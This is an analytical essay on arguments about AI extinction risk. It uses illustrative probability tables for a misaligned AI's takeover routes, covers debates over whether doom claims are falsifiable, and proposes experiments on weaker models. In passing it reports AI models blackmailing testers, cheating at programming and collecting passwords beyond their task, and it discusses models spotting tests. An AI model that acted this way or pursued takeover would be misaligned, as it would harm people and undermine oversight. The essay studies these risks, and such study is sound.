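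Walsh ranks "We'll never know" as the least probable scenario. If it means that AI kills everyone by some method, it includes the bioweapon and can't be less probable than the bioweapon alone. It can come last only if it means a method that isn't on the list. Walsh may mean that, but then the scenario's vagueness is no reason to think it improbable. Walsh offers the reassurance that superintelligence is perhaps some distance away, but that would also make the paperclip scenario less likely.

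The improbability of one story is also weak evidence that the total risk is low, because there may be many such stories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. If ten independent routes each had a 3 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 26 per cent.

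Here is a fuller illustration with made-up figures. Suppose a misaligned AI is trying to take over, and people have thought of four routes. An engineered disease has a 6 per cent chance of working, hijacked computer networks 5 per cent, industry that governments hand over willingly 10 per cent, and the manipulation of political leaders 4 per cent. If these are independent, the chance that all four fail is

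0.94 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.772,

so at least one works about 23 per cent of the time. Now let u be the chance that some route nobody has listed would work. The chance of a takeover becomes

1 − 0.772 × (1 − u).

| Chance that an unlisted route works (u) | Takeover, if such an AI tries | The same, if people block the disease route completely | Overall, if there is a 20% chance that such an AI exists and tries |
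|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 18% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% | 26% | 6% |
| 50% | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| 90% | 92% | 92% | 18% |

The four named routes are the same in every row, yet the second column runs from 23 to 92 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about diseases, networks, industry and politicians and still disagree widely about the danger. Blocking the disease route hardly reduces the danger if u is 90 per cent.

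The last column can never exceed 20 per cent, because even if an unknown route exists, a takeover still requires that someone builds the AI and that it wants power. Someone could therefore be almost certain that a hostile superintelligence would win and still think a takeover unlikely. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, which requires that the takeover also kills everyone. Greenblatt puts the chance of that at 25 per cent, which turns the 12 per cent in the third row into a 3 per cent chance of extinction.

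The sum also assumes that the routes are independent, and they probably aren't, because an AI clever enough to succeed by one route would be more likely to succeed by another. If all four named routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one succeeded would be no higher than the chance for any one of them.

### Why "anything is possible" gives no number

The conclusion now depends on u. The claim that a superintelligence might do anything doesn't show that u is high, only that it is above zero, so it could be 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

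Somebody with no idea whether any unlisted route would work might choose 50 per cent as a neutral figure. They might then divide those routes into biological, digital and psychological ones and, equally unsure about each group, give each 50 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is now 87.5 per cent, even though they have learned nothing more about AI.

People may also be unaware of things that would help them, such as defences nobody has thought of or a blind spot in the AI like the one that lets a weak program beat KataGo. Kraus likewise writes that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. People can decide to take precautions without believing any exact estimate of the risk.

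The figures people do give vary widely. Axios reports 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers the danger much smaller than that of nuclear war. Some figures are for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Yet Hinton also regards all such figures as wild guesses.

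Ball objects that the public accepts these guesses because they come from the people who make the technology. Marcus likewise sees less reason to trust AI researchers about how the world works outside their own field. These objections seem right for part of the calculation. Hubinger's job gives him unusually good information about whether companies can align their models, which affects the 20 per cent in the example above, but much less about whether armies, hospitals and governments could withstand an attack, and so about u.

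### The charge that nobody could prove it wrong

A claim is *falsifiable* if some observation could show that it is false. The philosopher Karl Popper made this a test of whether a theory is scientific, and Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails it. They ask what the theory predicts about the weaker AIs that come before a superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence itself. If the theory makes no testable predictions about the weaker AIs, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

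Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models. They list six kinds of case, including a Claude model that blackmailed people in tests, another that cheated at programming, and a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases are what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is human, not alien, since Hitler was a human being. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. replies that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is not human behaviour.

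Neither side points to a rule, set in advance, for telling an alien drive from a human one. Barnett and colleagues therefore also, to some extent, fit a theory to the cases afterwards, as they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

The accusation is stronger when it concerns good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post that partly agrees with Barnett and colleagues, says that whatever a sceptic shows about today's models, a pessimist can answer that the models are pretending or that future ones will be different.

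S.K. discounts good behaviour because no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that plotted to kill everyone would gain nothing. That makes the absence of plots weak evidence against the theory, but it is still evidence. If catching a plot would make someone more worried, a year without one has to make them slightly less worried. Suppose they think the theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and they expect a 5 per cent chance of catching a plot this year if it is right and a 1 per cent chance if it is wrong. Catching one should raise their confidence in the theory to 83 per cent, and not catching one should lower it to 49 per cent.

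A prediction with a method and a date is much easier to check. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That claim was falsifiable and turned out to be false, which is a good reason to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts less, though Shariatmadari accepts that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

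Hubinger's estimate also has a date, but it would be a poor test, because survival would be only weak evidence against the estimate, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise their view. Suppose a person in 2026 thinks Hubinger's estimate, taken as exactly 10 per cent, and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, their confidence in Hubinger's estimate should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent.

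Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. This claim is bold enough to test, because Yudkowsky would clearly have been wrong if somebody built a superintelligence and people were still flourishing decades later. But nobody could get that result without first taking the risk.

### Replies to the charge

The LessWrong discussion *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* begins with a reader's complaint that Bostrom and Yudkowsky list possible disasters instead of making one argument, so whenever a critic rules out one disaster, another appears. Someone replies that an aeroplane can also go wrong in many ways, and fixing one fault leaves the others, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable.

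The comparison shows that there is nothing wrong with having a list. In the table above, blocking one route lowers the total slightly. But aircraft engineers can use crash records to work out how often planes fail for a reason nobody expected. They have in effect measured u for aeroplanes, and nobody has done this for AI.

Another reader examines each premise of the argument separately. A proof that some method would reliably align a superintelligence would refute the premise that nobody knows how to align one. The premise that an unaligned superintelligence *could* be very dangerous is harder to refute because it is a claim about risk, which leaves people arguing about how large the risk is.

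The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the way some sceptics use Popper. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström's critics treated superintelligence like the black swan and assumed, until somebody built one, that nobody could do so this century. He calls this "vulgopopperianism". Someone with the opposite prejudice could just as well assume that superintelligence was coming until shown proof of an insurmountable obstacle. Häggström thinks the burden of proof should be the same for both.

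That dispute was about whether superintelligence is achievable by 2100, but the argument applies equally to unknown methods. A sceptic can demand to see the method before worrying, and a pessimist can demand proof that none exists before relaxing, but neither demand is likely to be met before an AI tries to take control. Häggström is right that this is no reason to favour the sceptic. But holding both hypotheses to the same standard doesn't make them equally likely, and it doesn't support a figure like 99.5 per cent.

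People who are very confident of an outcome should usually be able to predict something that happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be in the sky next week. Defenders of the pessimistic view reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, as with Vingean uncertainty. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. Yet physicists know the half-life only because they have watched many similar atoms. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right to distrust near-certainty about an outcome when nobody has measured anything like it, but they go too far if they treat the lack of early predictions as evidence that the danger is close to zero.

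### What people could test without knowing the method

The claim that an AI would win by an unknown method depends on three things that people can study in weaker AIs.

| Question | Result that should raise concern | Result that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Do AIs pursue the same aims in different situations? | An AI steers towards an aim nobody gave it in many unrelated tasks | Its unwanted aims change with the wording of a request and disappear when the task ends |
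| How large is their advantage in open-ended domains? | It beats people who have more resources and good AI advisers, by a margin that grows with each new model | Smarter models stop doing better once they have to wait for results from the real world |
| Do experts fail to foresee their strategies? | AIs often win by methods missing from the experts' lists | Nearly every win uses a method on the lists |

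S.K.'s explanation for the absence of plots suggests an experiment on the first question. If models behave well because rebellion looks certain to fail, they should behave worse when it looks likely to succeed. Researchers could write down their predictions, then put one model in many simulated companies, some with tight security and some where escape looks easy. If misbehaviour rose steadily with the apparent chance of success, people should worry more. If it stayed the same, S.K.'s explanation would look weaker. A model that recognised the test could spoil the result, so the researchers would also have to check its internal activity for signs of recognition.

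OpenAI's agents fall between the two results in the table, because some collected passwords their own tasks didn't need but showed no sign of wanting power after the test.

For the second question, it matters who the AI's opponent is. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that a person can get roughly even odds against a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. The relevant comparison is therefore between the best AI and people advised by the second-best. The review also questions whether intelligence alone brings power. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, because only governments could supply the resources their ideas required.

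Researchers could measure the advantage much as Kaufman does with missing chess pieces. An AI and a team of people with AI advisers could run competing businesses in a simulated market, each hiding its plans from the other. The researchers would raise the people's budget until the people won half the time. If people needed twice the AI's budget against one model and 20 times the AI's budget against a later one, an AI's poor starting position would seem to protect people less.

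Biology offers a real-world test. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week. Understanding AI doubts it, because living things may be too complicated for anyone to predict without slow experiments. Nobody can give the problem to a superintelligence yet, but laboratories can count how many rounds of experiments each new model needs to produce a working design. If the count kept falling towards one, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's guess. If it levelled off at ten, the need for experiments would look like a more serious limit on how fast an AI could work.

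The third question is closest to u. Before an AI attacks a copy of a company's network, security experts could list every method they expect it to use and seal the list. Suppose the AI gets in 12 times in 40 such trials, nine times by a listed method and three times by an unlisted one. Unlisted methods then succeeded in 7.5 per cent of trials, although with so few trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. The researchers could also show the three unlisted plans to other experts without saying whether they worked. If those experts dismissed the plans, that would be evidence for strong uncontainability, at least in network security.

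The 7.5 per cent could be too low or too high to use directly in the earlier formula. A simulated network offers the AI fewer options than the world does, which would make the figure too low, but the AI can also fail there as often as it likes without anyone shutting it down, which would make it too high. The trend would be more informative. If unlisted wins rose from 3 in 40 to 15 in 40 over several generations of models, even though the experts had more time and better AI to help them, anyone who had set u at 1 per cent should raise it. If unlisted wins stayed close to zero as the models became much more capable, anyone who had set u at 90 per cent should lower it.
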